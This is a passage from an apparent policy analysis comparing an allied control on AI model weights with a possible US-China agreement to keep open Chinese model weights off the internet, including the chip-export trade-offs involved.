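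Both arguments are reasonable, but they apply to different agreements. The allied control is achievable but provides very little delay, so governments should judge it as a security standard. An understanding with China could provide several times more delay, but Beijing would have to give up most of what makes its models attractive abroad, while American developers would give up much less because they already keep their best weights closed. China would want something in return, and Roytburg names looser chip controls as one of Xi's main requests in September. Bessent said after Shenzhen, however, that Nvidia's second-tier H200 was still the best chip China could buy with a license. Better chips would also help Chinese developers train stronger models, which the agreement would then have to keep off the internet.
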